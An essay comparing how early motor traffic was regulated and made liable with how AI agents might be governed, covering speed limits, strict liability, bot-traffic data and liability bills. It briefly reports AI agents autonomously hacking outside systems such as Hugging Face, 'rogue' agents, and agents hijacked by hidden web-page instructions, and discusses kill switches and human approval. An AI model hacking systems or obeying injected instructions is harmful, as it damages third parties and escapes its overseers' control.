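# Lessons from early motor traffic for sharing the world with AI agents

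## Streets when cars arrived, and AI agents among people today

Motor cars spread through American and British cities between the 1890s and the 1920s, on streets where people had until then gone on foot or behind horses. The cars were fast and heavy, and it took decades of quarrels, court cases and legislation to settle who should give way, who should pay for injuries, and what a street was for. Some writers on law and artificial intelligence look back to that period because another kind of fast machine has begun to work among people. An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as browsing, buying, writing code or sending messages, with little step-by-step direction. The person or organisation it acts for is its *principal*. Agents now operate on websites, in markets and inside institutions whose procedures were designed for people who read, think and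 type at human speed. City streets in 1905 and websites in 2026 are both examples of *mixed traffic*, meaning spaces that fast machines share with slower people.

### The street before the car

City streets around 1900 were crowded and slow. Norton (2007), in *Street Rivals*, a history of how American pedestrians lost the roadway, lists horse-drawn vehicles, streetcars, walkers, pushcart vendors and children at play among the regular users. Most of them moved at between a walk, about three miles per hour, and a trot. Legislators meant early American speed limits to hold cars to the pace of older vehicles, and in 1906 the median limit in cities was ten miles per hour. Streets were already dangerous before cars arrived. Pearl (2020), in *Hands Off the Wheel*, a law article on driverless cars, points out that horsecars (trams that horses pulled along rails) had put heavy equipment among unprotected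 people well before the first motorist appeared, and that electric trolleys and bicycles had since joined them.

A custom with legal backing opened the street to everyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. Even the most restrictive reading of pedestrians' rights, according to Robbins Stoeckel, Connecticut's first motor vehicle commissioner, was that "All travelers have equal rights on the highway." Norton quotes him in *When Cities Treated Cars as Dangerous Intruders*, alongside a 1926 traffic survey of Chicago whose author found nothing in the law to stop a pedestrian from using any part of any roadway at any time. The authorities could, however, forbid people to leave vehicles standing where they blocked the way. People made themselves at home in the street. In 1914 the Chamber of Commerce of Rome, New York, ran a safety campaign that asked residents not to "visit in the street" or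 manicure their nails on the streetcar tracks, but it had little success.

Norton attributes the custom to the Anglo-American legal tradition, so British pedestrians started from much the same position. But British law had been stricter on self-propelled road vehicles, which until 1896 could go no faster than walking pace and had to have a person walking ahead of them.

### The car arrives

Pearl, who draws largely on the historian Clay McShane, supplies most of the dates for the United States, and Norton supplies the last one.

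- 1901: Connecticut passes the first state motor vehicle law. Other states and cities follow with licensing schemes and traffic rules of their own.
- 1904: Crowds in New York City attack cars at least thirteen times, mostly with stones. During the summer police have to protect motorists along several main streets.
- 1907: State laws have multiplied so far that car makers and the American Automobile Association, a motorists' club, lobby Congress for a single federal licensing and registration law.
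- 1908: Some 255 American companies are making cars.
- 1912: Motor vehicles outnumber horse-drawn carriages in New York.
- 1930: Most Americans now accept, some of them grudgingly, that streets are chiefly for motor traffic.

Pearl says American cities changed from carriages to motor vehicles in only ten years. That is about right for the vehicles, but the argument over who belonged in the road went on for nearly two decades more. In 1920 a Milwaukee schoolteacher named Bessie Buckley, distressed by accidents to children, wrote to her newspaper to ask whether streets were "for commercial and pleasure traffic alone", and Norton judges that the question was still far from settled. He thinks that most people in 1910, including many motorists, would have held anyone who drove faster than the older vehicles solely responsible for the consequences. "Used as intended, the car was a misuser of streets,"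 he writes, since speed was a large part of what made a car worth buying.

Norton estimates that traffic probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, nearly sixty a day and three or four times the toll of the decade before. The total is uncertain because people at the time already disagreed about how to estimate it. In cities, about three in four of the dead were pedestrians. That proportion is rough, since it comes from a Philadelphia traffic survey and a magazine article of the period, but even if the true figure was much lower, many of the people who died had never chosen to take part in motoring.

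### AI agents in the present mixture

Lee and Becker wrote *Your site, your rules* for Cloudflare, an American company that carries and protects traffic for more than a fifth of the web. They sort automated visitors by what they do on a site. Crawlers collect pages, either to build a search index or to train an AI model. An agent comes to do a particular job, usually at once, and often a person is waiting for the result. It may fetch a page so that a chatbot can answer a question, or operate an ordinary web browser by clicking links and filling in forms. Some bots go through a shop's checkout on a customer's behalf. Programmers also use agents heavily. The payments company Stripe reported that 70% of the commands people and programs use to reach its data now come from agents, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*. Agents can also interact with one another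 for long periods without human intervention, and an essay from SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, describes this as part of what sets them apart from earlier software.

Bots now make most requests for web pages, but people still make most web requests overall, according to Cloudflare's data. Cloudflare's report *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear, July 2026) put the non-human share above 50% for the first time. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had announced the crossover on 3 June and admitted that he had not expected it before 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bots have now passed human traffic online, Cloudflare boss laments* (2026). The figure was 57.5% and covered requests for web pages. Cloudflare also publishes data on requests of every kind, including the images and scripts that a page loads. On that count,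 bots made 35.5% of requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.1% a year earlier, according to TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026). A person's browser fetches those images and scripts and many bots skip them, which would explain much of the difference.

Most of these bots are not agents, either. Weiss and colleagues found that 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 served AI training. According to TechnologyChecker, requests that bots made in response to a user's action were 3.7% of AI crawling in the third quarter. IBM quotes a specialist named Whitnah, who points out that older kinds of bots, such as scrapers and search indexers, have outnumbered people online for a long time, and calls the crossover "a bit of a shift, but not a seismic one". That is a fair correction to the headlines, but it probably understates the agents' presence, because an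 agent that operates a normal browser looks much like a person to the systems that count traffic.

AI agents are multiplying. Cloudflare counted a more than fifteenfold rise in "user action" crawling during 2025, and by September 2026 agents were the fastest-growing part of automated traffic on its network, according to its report *The Internet has a second audience* (2026). HUMAN Security, another security firm, reported growth of 7,851% in a year for agents that click and fill in forms. DataDome measured a 41.5% rise in agent traffic in the third quarter of 2026 and found Meta's AI system Muse reaching sensitive online forms, as reported by Pogorelec (2026) in *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*. All of these firms sell tools for managing bots and gain from alarming numbers, and a figure like 7,851% mostly means that the starting point was tiny. The research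 firm PitchBook, cited by Osmonbekov, estimates that agents handle about 1% of the roughly $20 trillion of work they could plausibly take on. If the parallel with motor traffic holds at all, the web of 2026 looks more like the New York of 1904 than that of 1912, because in both the new machines do a small part of the business, their numbers are climbing fast, and people are already quarrelling about them.

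People using the web read and decide more slowly than AI agents, and measures against bots now get in some people's way. A University of Bamberg study cited by Osmonbekov found that bot-detection systems mistakenly obstructed 7% to 15% of real traffic. Site owners often depend on income from advertisements that only people look at. Weiss and colleagues report that human visits fell by as much as 40% in under a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories. In July, Cloudflare announced that from 15 September it would by default block training crawlers and agents from pages with advertisements on newly added sites. Site owners are also turning away more crawlers in general. TechnologyChecker found that 37% of crawler requests met an error response in the third quarter, up from 14% a year before.

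Courts and agencies are slower still. SIPRI recalls the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to one another contributed to a fall in the American stock market that cost about $1 trillion and lasted fifteen minutes, too short a time for any regulator to convene a meeting. Courts also need a defendant. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) discuss a recent cyberattack that OpenAI agents carried out autonomously on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Investigators eventually traced it to OpenAI, but the three worry that victims of untraceable agents will have no recourse. They want any identification scheme to work for an agent that exists for 20 milliseconds as well as for one that exists for 20 years.

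### Norms, conventions and liability

A *norm* is a shared expectation about how people ought to behave, which they uphold through approval, blame or ridicule. A Philadelphia newspaper editor upheld one when he reproached motorists for driving past standing streetcars and so keeping pedestrians from crossing. A *convention* is a regular way of coordinating that each party follows because the others do. Americans drive on the right and the British on the left, and neither side is better, but a driver who ignores the local choice puts himself in danger. Someone who breaks a norm, by contrast, may well benefit. The speeding motorist got home sooner, so the deterrent had to come from other people's blame. The same is true on the web of robots.txt, a small file in which a site owner states what bots may and may not take. Lee and Becker make clear that the file expresses a preference and blocks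 nothing, so a crawler's operator who ignores it gains pages and loses, at most, reputation.

*Right of way* is a rule for who goes first when two parties want the same space or resource. In the 1910s, custom gave pedestrians priority over cars on American crosswalks.

Suppose a driver going slowly, with his eyes on the road, hits a child who runs out from behind a parked wagon. Under *negligence*, a person is liable only for harm he causes by failing to take reasonable care, so this driver owes nothing, though he would owe damages if he had been looking at a shop window. Under *strict liability*, he owes damages either way, because he caused the harm. American juries of the 1920s often came close to strict liability in practice. A safety expert quoted by Norton complained in 1923 that the average juryman's policy was "to make the automobile owner pay", whoever was at fault.

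### What an argument from history needs

People who argue from historical analogy identify the feature that produced a known outcome in an old case, find the same feature in a new case, and expect a similar result. For the argument to hold, the account of the old case must be true, and the feature must have caused the outcome, not merely been present at the time. The new case must share that feature and have no other property that would cancel its effect. If the conclusion is advice, the old outcome must also have been good, or at least better than the available alternatives. Cars had taken over American streets by 1930, but whether they should have done so on those terms is a separate question, and any answer has to take account of 210,000 deaths.

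Pearl's article makes an argument of this type. She holds that law played a smaller part in the change from horses to cars than cost, convenience and consumers' tastes, and she predicts that the same will be true of driverless cars. Norton denies the historical premise. In his account, car makers, dealers and motoring clubs, who called their common interest "motordom", fought for the change through laws, social norms and engineering standards. He rejects the idea that it was a natural evolution or the product of a free market. The two accounts may be partly compatible, since demand could explain why so many cars came and motordom's campaign could explain the terms on which they used the streets. But anyone who wants to draw a lesson about the role of law has to decide between them first.

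Pearl also shows that similar attacks can have different causes. She compares the stones New Yorkers threw at cars in 1904 with nearly two dozen attacks on driverless test cars in Chandler, Arizona, in the two years to December 2018. Pearl argues that the New Yorkers were reacting to a real increase in danger. The Arizona attackers seem to have been motivated partly by a pedestrian's death in a nearby town, but also by fear for drivers' jobs and distrust of large corporations. A remedy that would have calmed one group might therefore do nothing for the other.

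When applying a lesson from cars to AI agents, it is useful to say which feature of the car the lesson depends on. Being much faster than everyone else in a shared space carries over quite well, but size and weight do not. Hadfield and colleagues add that agents, unlike people, can split into several versions, exist as identical copies or merge with other agents. Cars don't do this either, so a lesson that relies on each machine remaining one identifiable object needs extra support.

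The history of early motor traffic can lead people to five different views about AI agents. The first is that the faster party should carry the burden, so whoever sends a machine into a space that people already use must restrain it and answer for the harm it does. The second is that ordinary law and markets will adapt, with judges, insurers and customers extending existing rules to new cases and little need for a special code. The third is that machines should be registered, licensed and insured, and Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier they propose for agents to a licence plate. The fourth is that people and places should adapt to the machines, with websites, offices and habits changing to suit agents, much as cities rebuilt their roads and taught pedestrians to stay out of them. The fifth is that right-of-way conventions should grow from use, because people and machines that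 meet often enough will work out who goes first.

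## The view that the faster party should carry the burden

Motorists, not walkers, made the streets of 1905 more dangerous, and they did it for their own convenience. On this view, that is the main reason motorists should prevent the harm and pay for whatever they fail to prevent. The motorist chose to drive, enjoyed the speed and could slow down whenever he liked. The walker could protect himself only by giving up a street he had always used.

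Governments acted on this idea in two ways. Some restricted cars so tightly that they could do little harm, and others allowed them on the road but made their keepers pay for accidents.

### Restricting the machine

Before cars were sold in Britain, its laws restricted steam traction engines, which hauled heavy loads along roads full of horses. Parliament at first allowed them ten miles per hour in the country and five in towns, according to the encyclopedia article *Locomotive Acts*. The Locomotives Act 1865 cut these limits to four and two. It also required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk sixty yards ahead with a red flag. *The Law of Locomotives*, a guide for employers in the trade magazine Commercial Motor, explained that drivers had to leave other traffic as much room as possible and risked a fine of ten pounds for speeding. Parliament dropped the flag in 1878. The *Locomotives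 on Highways Act 1896* eased the limits for cars, allowing light vehicles fourteen miles per hour if they carried a bell and, after dark, a lamp.

The red flag rule was a sound way to protect other people on the road. The engine's owner paid the wages of the extra man who carried the flag, and everyone else could carry on as before. The rule also kept the engine slow, which mattered little for a traction engine dragging a threshing machine but would have taken away most of the reason to own a car. The red flag has become a joke about timid lawmakers, and historians argue over whether it held back British car makers.

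American speed limits had the same drawback for motorists, and states were slow to relax them. Norton reports that Indiana allowed eight miles per hour in cities in 1906 and only ten by 1919, and that local authorities often set limits below those of their state. Judges supported restriction too. In 1923 a judge in New York City's traffic court said that nobody had an inherent right to run an automobile. Driving was a privilege, which the state could limit as it thought necessary or withdraw. If that is right, the burden is on the motorist to justify his speed, not on the walker to justify being in the road. In 1919 Bruce Cobb, a magistrate in the same city, made drivers responsible even for the safety of a pedestrian who "darts obliquely across a crowded thorofare", according to Norton. He feared that if the law confined people to crossings, selfish drivers would come to think the rest of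 the street was theirs, which is roughly what happened.

Police could hardly enforce low speed limits, so some people wanted cars fitted with a *governor*, a device that stops the engine from driving the vehicle above a set speed. "Gear them down to fifteen or twenty miles per hour", one man wrote to the *St. Louis Star* in 1923, "and quit joking about speed limit laws". When the magazine *American City* surveyed police chiefs, 318 favoured compulsory governors and 161 opposed them. The chiefs suggested a higher maximum speed, about 35 miles per hour on average.

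Cincinnati put the idea to a vote in 1923. More than 42,000 people, over a tenth of the population, signed petitions for an ordinance requiring cars to have governors that would shut off the engine at 25 miles per hour. The city's car dealers and their allies were terrified and paid for a massive "vote no" campaign. The ordinance lost by seven to one. Norton treats the episode as the moment when motordom learned that it would have to fight for the car's place in the city. The campaign must have helped, but advertising alone probably doesn't explain so large a margin. Many voters may have owned a car by then, or hoped to. The result is evidence against the assumption that a slower majority will always vote to restrain a faster minority.

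### Making the keeper pay

Germany let cars go faster, but its motor vehicle law of 3 May 1909 made the *keeper* of a car liable for deaths, injuries and damage that arose from running it. Victims did not have to prove that anyone had driven badly. The keeper is the person who runs the car on his own account and controls its use, whether or not he legally owns it. The idea came from the railways, as von Gadow (2002) shows in *Die Zähmung des Automobils durch die Gefährdungshaftung* ("The Taming of the Automobile through Strict Liability"). Prussia had passed a railway law with such a liability rule in 1838, and the new German Empire had followed with its own in 1871. The car law was agreed only after a draft in 1906, a counter-draft, and another draft in 1908.

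Members of the Reichstag had proposed that whoever operated the car should pay unless he could prove that force majeure or the victim's own fault had caused the accident. The law that passed gave keepers a broader defence, the *unavoidable event*. A keeper escaped liability if he proved that the accident was unavoidable, for example because of the behaviour of the victim, an outsider or an animal, and that no defect or failure in the car had caused it. He also had to show that he and the driver had taken every care the circumstances called for, which courts took to mean more than ordinary reasonable care.

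The defence could still defeat a sympathetic claim. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports a case in which a father stood behind his parked car at the roadside, holding his children by their clothes. As another car passed, one child tore loose and ran into the road, and the bumper broke the child's thigh. The accident insurer sued the driver, the keeper and their liability insurer. The court dismissed the claim because the driver could not have avoided the collision. In cases like this one, the strict liability law of 1909 left victims no better off than a negligence rule would have.

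A reform in 2002 closed most of this gap. Under today's *Road Traffic Act*, only force majeure frees a keeper from liability to an injured pedestrian, which is close to what the Reichstag motion had proposed about a century earlier. A keeper can still plead an unavoidable event against the keeper of another vehicle. A victim's own fault still reduces what he receives. But the reform also exempted young children from blame for traffic accidents, and a 2004 ruling in the University of Texas School of Law's *Tort Law*, a collection of German decisions, confined that exemption to cases where the particular dangers of motor traffic had put the child in difficulty. The Act ties the burden to speed by exempting vehicles that cannot exceed 20 kilometres per hour, but a vehicle that is driving itself gets no exemption. The keeper's maximum payment for deaths and injuries in one accident also doubles,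 from five to ten million euros, when the car was driving itself.

French judges reached a similar rule without a motor law. In 1925 a lorry belonging to a Belfort department store hit and badly injured a girl named Lise Jand'heur. On 13 February 1930 France's highest civil court applied to the lorry a general sentence in the Civil Code about liability for things in one's custody. Under this rule, the custodian of a thing that causes harm must pay, even if he proves he did nothing wrong, unless he proves force majeure or some other outside cause. In 1985 a law named after the justice minister, Robert Badinter, removed the defence of force majeure in traffic accidents. An injured pedestrian can now recover damages for bodily harm unless his own inexcusable fault was the only cause. Victims under sixteen or over seventy can recover damages even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury.

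Both countries increased the burden on motorists over the twentieth century, while car ownership grew enormously. This is evidence against the fear that making motorists pay would end motoring. It does not prove that the rules were the best available, and compulsory insurance spread their cost.

### Why a careful driver may still drive too much

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, gave an argument for strict liability that does not depend on sympathy for victims. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) judges each rule by what people gain from their activities minus what accidents and precautions cost. He assumes that people are neutral about risk and that courts cost nothing to run, and he leaves fairness aside. People can reduce accidents by taking more care on each trip or by making fewer trips. Courts are good at judging care, but they rarely ask whether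 the trip was worth making.

Suppose a trip is worth 6 to a driver. Driving carefully reduces that value by 2 because it takes more time and trouble, but it also cuts the expected harm to walkers from 10 to 5. Under negligence he pays for harm only if he was careless, while under strict liability he pays even if he was careful.

| Driver's choice | Gain to everyone together | Driver's gain under negligence | Driver's gain under strict liability |
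|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives carelessly | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 | 6 − 10 = −4 |
| Drives carefully | 6 − 2 − 5 = −1 | 6 − 2 = 4 | 6 − 2 − 5 = −1 |

Both rules deter careless driving. But even the careful trip places a greater burden on the driver and walkers together than it is worth. Under negligence the driver makes it anyway, because the remaining harm of 5 falls on other people. Under strict liability he stays at home. The same is true of every trip worth more than 2 and less than 7. A trip worth 9 to the driver takes place under either rule, as it should, so strict liability does not amount to a ban on driving. It only makes the driver take into account the harm to the people he endangers. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity*, a law article that applies the argument to motorists, points out that courts check a defendant's speed but not his mileage.

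The argument fits software agents at least as well as cars. A driver can only drive for so many hours a day, but a principal can tell an agent to compare prices at five hundred shops to save a few pence. Even if each visit is polite and careful, the shops pay to serve all of them. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne raises the same question about more serious harm, asking whether negligence provides an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the danger that agents pose to outsiders. That remaining danger is the 5 in the example.

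Strict liability needs a defence for the walker's carelessness, because walkers can take care too. Suppose a walker can look before crossing, which is trouble he values at 1 and which cuts the harm from a careful driver's trip from 5 to 2. If the driver pays for everything, looking saves the walker no money, so he may not bother. If the walker's carelessness counts as a defence, he bears the 5 himself whenever he fails to look, so looking is worth the trouble. The driver then expects to pay only 2. The trip's value of 6, minus 2 for the driver's care, 1 for the walker's trouble and 2 for the remaining harm, leaves 1 for everyone together. The driver himself gains 2, so he goes. The defence makes the trip worth making, which it would not be if walkers didn't look.

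Fear of injury keeps pedestrians careful even when they expect compensation, because no payment fully makes up for a broken leg. This is a decent reason for French law to ignore most of their mistakes. Losses online are more often purely financial, and a shop owner who expected full compensation for every loss to a rogue agent would have little reason to choose a good password. A defence based on the victim's carelessness therefore matters more for AI agents than for cars.

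Some duties of care would push the burden back onto the slower party, though. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) describes a June 2026 ruling in which a German court held Google liable for false answers in its AI search summaries. Google had argued that users could check the answers themselves and knew better than to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and treated the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. If it had accepted Google's arguments, the burden of checking would have fallen on everyone who searched.

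Even with the defence, strict liability is imperfect on Shavell's own terms. A walker who looks carefully and gets full compensation has no financial reason to avoid needless walks beside a busy road. No liability rule gives both drivers and walkers the right incentive about how much to drive or walk, because only the side that bears the remaining harm will take it into account when deciding whether to go out. The case for placing that harm on the driver is strongest when driving less would prevent more accidents than walking less would.

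American law imposes strict liability on a few activities, such as blasting, and courts generally require that the activity be both dangerous and uncommon. The requirement that it be uncommon has excluded ordinary driving, and would exclude AI agents once everybody uses them. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), Shavell defends the requirement of danger but calls the requirement of uncommonness a logical error with perverse consequences. A driver is no less dangerous to a walker because the neighbours have bought cars too, and the total harm grows with every new car.

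History gives less support to the idea that new machines naturally lead to strict liability. Gifford (2018), in *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, argues that a technology changes liability rules depending on how often it injures people, how badly, how hard claims are to prove, and how useful society thinks it is. In his account, American law was largely strict before industrialization and moved to negligence in the mid-nineteenth century because the railways faced so many grave claims and seemed so valuable. But Prussia had made its railways strictly liable in 1838, which makes it hard to believe that the technology alone decided the rule, and Gifford allows that politics and ideology also play a part. For driverless cars he predicts something like workers' compensation, in which victims recover limited damages without proving fault. For AI agents, his factors seem to favor different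 rules, since the agents' actions are hard to trace and prove but many people think them extremely useful.

### Slowing AI agents down

Several ordinary restraints on AI agents resemble the old restraints on cars. A *request limit*, for example, works like a speed limit, except that the website enforces it automatically. The website counts how many pages or transactions a visitor requests in a given period and refuses any above a set number until the period ends. But an operator can spread an agent's requests over many network addresses, which makes it hard to tell that they come from the same agent.

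A *spending cap* limits how much an agent may pay out in one purchase or one day. It is more like the Cincinnati governor, since the agent cannot exceed it whether or not anyone is watching. But a cap mainly protects the principal's bank account. An agent with a budget of ten pounds can still delete a stranger's files or send a thousand unwanted messages, so a cap only partly satisfies this view.

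Under a rule of *human approval*, an agent prepares a consequential act, such as a payment, a deletion or a signature, and then waits until a person agrees. Like the man with the red flag, this rule slows the machine to a human pace. It is much less restrictive than the flag, because the agent can read, search and draft at full speed and has to stop only where it could do harm. Parliament made traction engines follow the flag even along empty lanes. The rule depends on the approver's attention, and someone who receives forty requests an hour will probably start to agree without reading them.

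The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it days after OpenAI disclosed an incident involving two of its models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). Unlike a speed governor, the switch does nothing until somebody notices the danger, which may come too late, since the flash crash of 2010 was over in well under an hour.

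At present, much of the work of restraining agents falls on site owners, who buy tools to detect bots. People who think the faster party should carry the burden would want operators to build limits into their agents instead, and liability is one way to make them do so. A model law from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, would have courts consider an AI model's mechanisms for human control when deciding whether it is defective. A developer that sold an agent without such controls would then be in the same position as a car maker that sold a car without brakes.

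### Making developers or deployers pay

In the autumn of 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would class AI systems as products. According to *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a summary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, people harmed by a system could sue its developer over a faulty design, a missing warning or a broken express promise, and could also bring strict-liability claims. *Deployers*, the businesses that put a system to use, would be liable for misusing it or modifying it without authorisation. A deployer could ask a court to drop it from the case if the developer was available and solvent. The bill is less strict than it sounds, because much of it makes developers liable for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care.

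The debate moved on to agents in 2026, after companies disclosed a wave of incidents in which their models had hacked outside systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Hawley argued that an agent is a product, and that its makers should be held responsible if they made it recklessly and it crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank. His plan would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). He then introduced a bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, that would make operators and developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to Graham's *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (2026).

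Recklessness is a weak standard for victims. A reckless driver knows that he is running a serious risk and runs it anyway, so a company that was merely careless could escape liability, and so could every careful one. In the worked example, nobody would pay the 5, and some careless drivers would not pay the 10 either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University who testified at the same hearing, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers instead. He also pointed out that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a test that legislators wrote with human culprits in mind. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, drafted the CLAIM Act, a bill that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them.

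The clearest proposal for strict liability covers only disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model bill for American states under which a developer would pay for all the catastrophic harm its model causes, without victims having to prove a defect. Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a billion dollars of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure, in one event or over twelve months. Developers could not use as a defence that the model "acted on its own". If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the whole sum from any of them. A developer that published its model's *weights*, the numbers that make the model work, would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after release.

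The bill applies only to general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. This exempts small companies, but the amount of training computation is the wrong measure. The old British law at least used speed, whereas this threshold exempts any dangerous model trained with less computation.

Illinois legislators have considered nearly the opposite rule. Senate Bill 3444, which PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes, uses almost the same threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of property damage, but would protect the developer above it. A company would owe nothing if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), a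 policy report on harm by agents, calls this kind of immunity a "carrot" and liability a "stick". The argument for the carrot is that companies will be more open about their problems if they need not fear lawsuits. But under the Illinois bill, the losses would fall on the victims of a disaster, who have the least say in how anyone builds the model.

### Cost, small firms and the search for a keeper

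Critics of heavier liability worry about what society would lose. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy, and most Republicans at the 2026 hearing stressed the race with China. A variation on Shavell's example illustrates the worry. Suppose the driver is also bringing a neighbour medicine that is worth 3 to her, and she pays nothing for it. The careful trip is now worth 6 + 3 − 2 − 5 = 2 in total. Under strict liability the driver still expects to lose 1, so he stays at home and she goes without. If AI agents bring large benefits to people who never pay for them, strict liability will suppress some useful work.

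Defenders of strict liability can reply that the harm of 5 exists under any liability rule, and that under negligence it falls on a walker whom the driver did not consult. The Conversation's *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026) argues that requiring strict liability would shift the risk from society to companies that seek vast revenues from AI. If the neighbour's medicine is worth 3, she or the public could pay for the delivery, which seems fairer than leaving injured walkers to bear the loss. The reply is less convincing where the benefits are so widely spread that nobody can collect payment for them.

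The objection about small firms is that strict liability could ruin them, or fail to influence them because they have too little to lose. Suppose the harm in the example is an accident costing 100, with a 10% chance if the driver is careless and a 5% chance if he is careful. A driver who owns only 30 can never pay more than that, so under strict liability he expects to pay 3 if careless and 1.5 if careful. Care saves him 1.5 but costs 2, so he drives carelessly. Under negligence, he would pay nothing if he took care, which would save him 3, so he would drive carefully. The stricter rule therefore produces more dangerous driving when the driver cannot pay for the harm. The usual answer is to require insurance.

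Large developers often use contracts to push liability onto smaller businesses that can't test or repair the underlying model. The Future of Life Institute's model bills would void such terms. Its catastrophe bill also exempts deployers and users altogether. That protects small firms, but the bill would not help a shop that lost three thousand dollars to a stranger's agent.

The hardest objection is that it may be unclear who an AI agent's keeper is. A car in a street accident has someone running it, but an AI agent may depend on one company's model, a second company's software and a third company's computers, while someone else gives it the job. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that the system can keep changing after release, so a chatbot that was safe at launch may later become harmful. The Trump administration wants to rely heavily on lawsuits to keep AI safe, and Eastland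 (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects conflicts over who pays. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that some experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents at all.

The rule that makes employers liable for wrongs their staff commit at work would not cover AI agents that have no legal duties, even if the law treated them as employees. The rule applies only if the employee has committed a wrong, as the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out, and software with no duties cannot breach one. The institute would solve this by giving AI agents duties of their own. A keeper rule avoids the problem, because nobody has to decide whether a car behaved wrongly before its keeper pays.

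German courts have also been deciding who counts as a vehicle's keeper for over a century. Their test asks who uses the vehicle on his own account and who has control over it. Von Gadow dates the test's formative phase to 1911–1913, although judges went on refining it for decades. When leasing became common, the Federal Court of Justice decided in 1983 that a lessee could be the keeper. According to juraexamen.info, a website on German law, the reasoning was that the lessee may use the car when and where he likes, while the leasing company merely owns it. By the same test, a business that uses an agent for its own profit, chooses its tasks and can stop it would be that agent's keeper.

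Under the present Act, someone who takes a car without permission is liable in the keeper's place, but the keeper must pay as well if his own fault made the taking possible. This rule would fit an attacker who hijacks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page. If a tractor and trailer injure someone, the victim can recover from the keeper of either, and the tractor's keeper normally bears the cost ultimately. The same rule could apply to an agent and a separate tool it operates.

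A leasing company does not steer the car, but an AI developer shapes every decision its model makes and may change the model overnight without asking the business that uses it. Most of the American proposals therefore target developers. The two kinds of liability can work together, with the keeper paying the victim promptly and then claiming from the developer if the model was at fault. Armbrüster, in *The Future of Motor Liability and Insurance for Automated and Autonomous Driving*, finds that self-driving technology need not shift the main burden from motorists to manufacturers, because strict keeper liability with compulsory insurance already protects victims well. Whether this would work as well for agents depends on whether victims can find out whose agent harmed them, and it is much easier to avoid being identified online than on the road.

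Liability also applies only after the harm is done. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that for the most powerful AI models, liability is inadequate on its own and in some respects perverse, since society relies heavily on developers to discover the dangers. A company that investigates a risk produces documents that a plaintiff can use to show that it knew. Strict liability removes part of this incentive to stay ignorant, because the company pays whether it knew or not and so benefits from finding the fault first. But strict liability does nothing about a disaster too large for any company to pay for. For that case, Ramakrishnan wants government or neutral experts to check developers' work in advance, which is again a form of restriction.

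## The view that ordinary law and markets will adapt

Legislators who write rules for a new machine in its first years have to guess which of its dangers will matter. Judges see the dangers one lawsuit at a time, with the facts in front of them, and can decide most cases on long-established principles of carelessness and responsibility. Buyers and insurers avoid machines that work badly. People who hold this view accept that cars killed walkers and that AI agents will do harm, but they argue that nobody can tell early on which special rules would help, while a bad rule starts doing damage at once. In late 2017, after residents complained about safety, New York City banned electric bikes on public streets, with fines of up to $500. Many of the riders delivered restaurant meals for a living. Pearl recounts that within about six months the mayor had to allow the bikes again, at speeds under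 twenty miles per hour.

### Horses, owners and borrowed cars

Most of the first car lawsuits were about horses. In a typical case, according to the legal scholar Kyle Graham, whom Pearl quotes, the plaintiff complained that the sight or noise of a car had frightened a horse, which then hurt its rider or the people in its carriage. Such suits lasted into the 1910s. In the Supreme Court of Georgia's *Williams v. Raper* (1913), a man alleged that a car had rounded a sharp curve at forty miles per hour and scared his horse into overturning his buggy. By then Georgia had a motor law, and he relied on its limit of six miles per hour. But judges hardly needed a new theory for these cases, because they could ask whether the driver had been careless towards other people on the road, as they would have asked about a man who galloped past.

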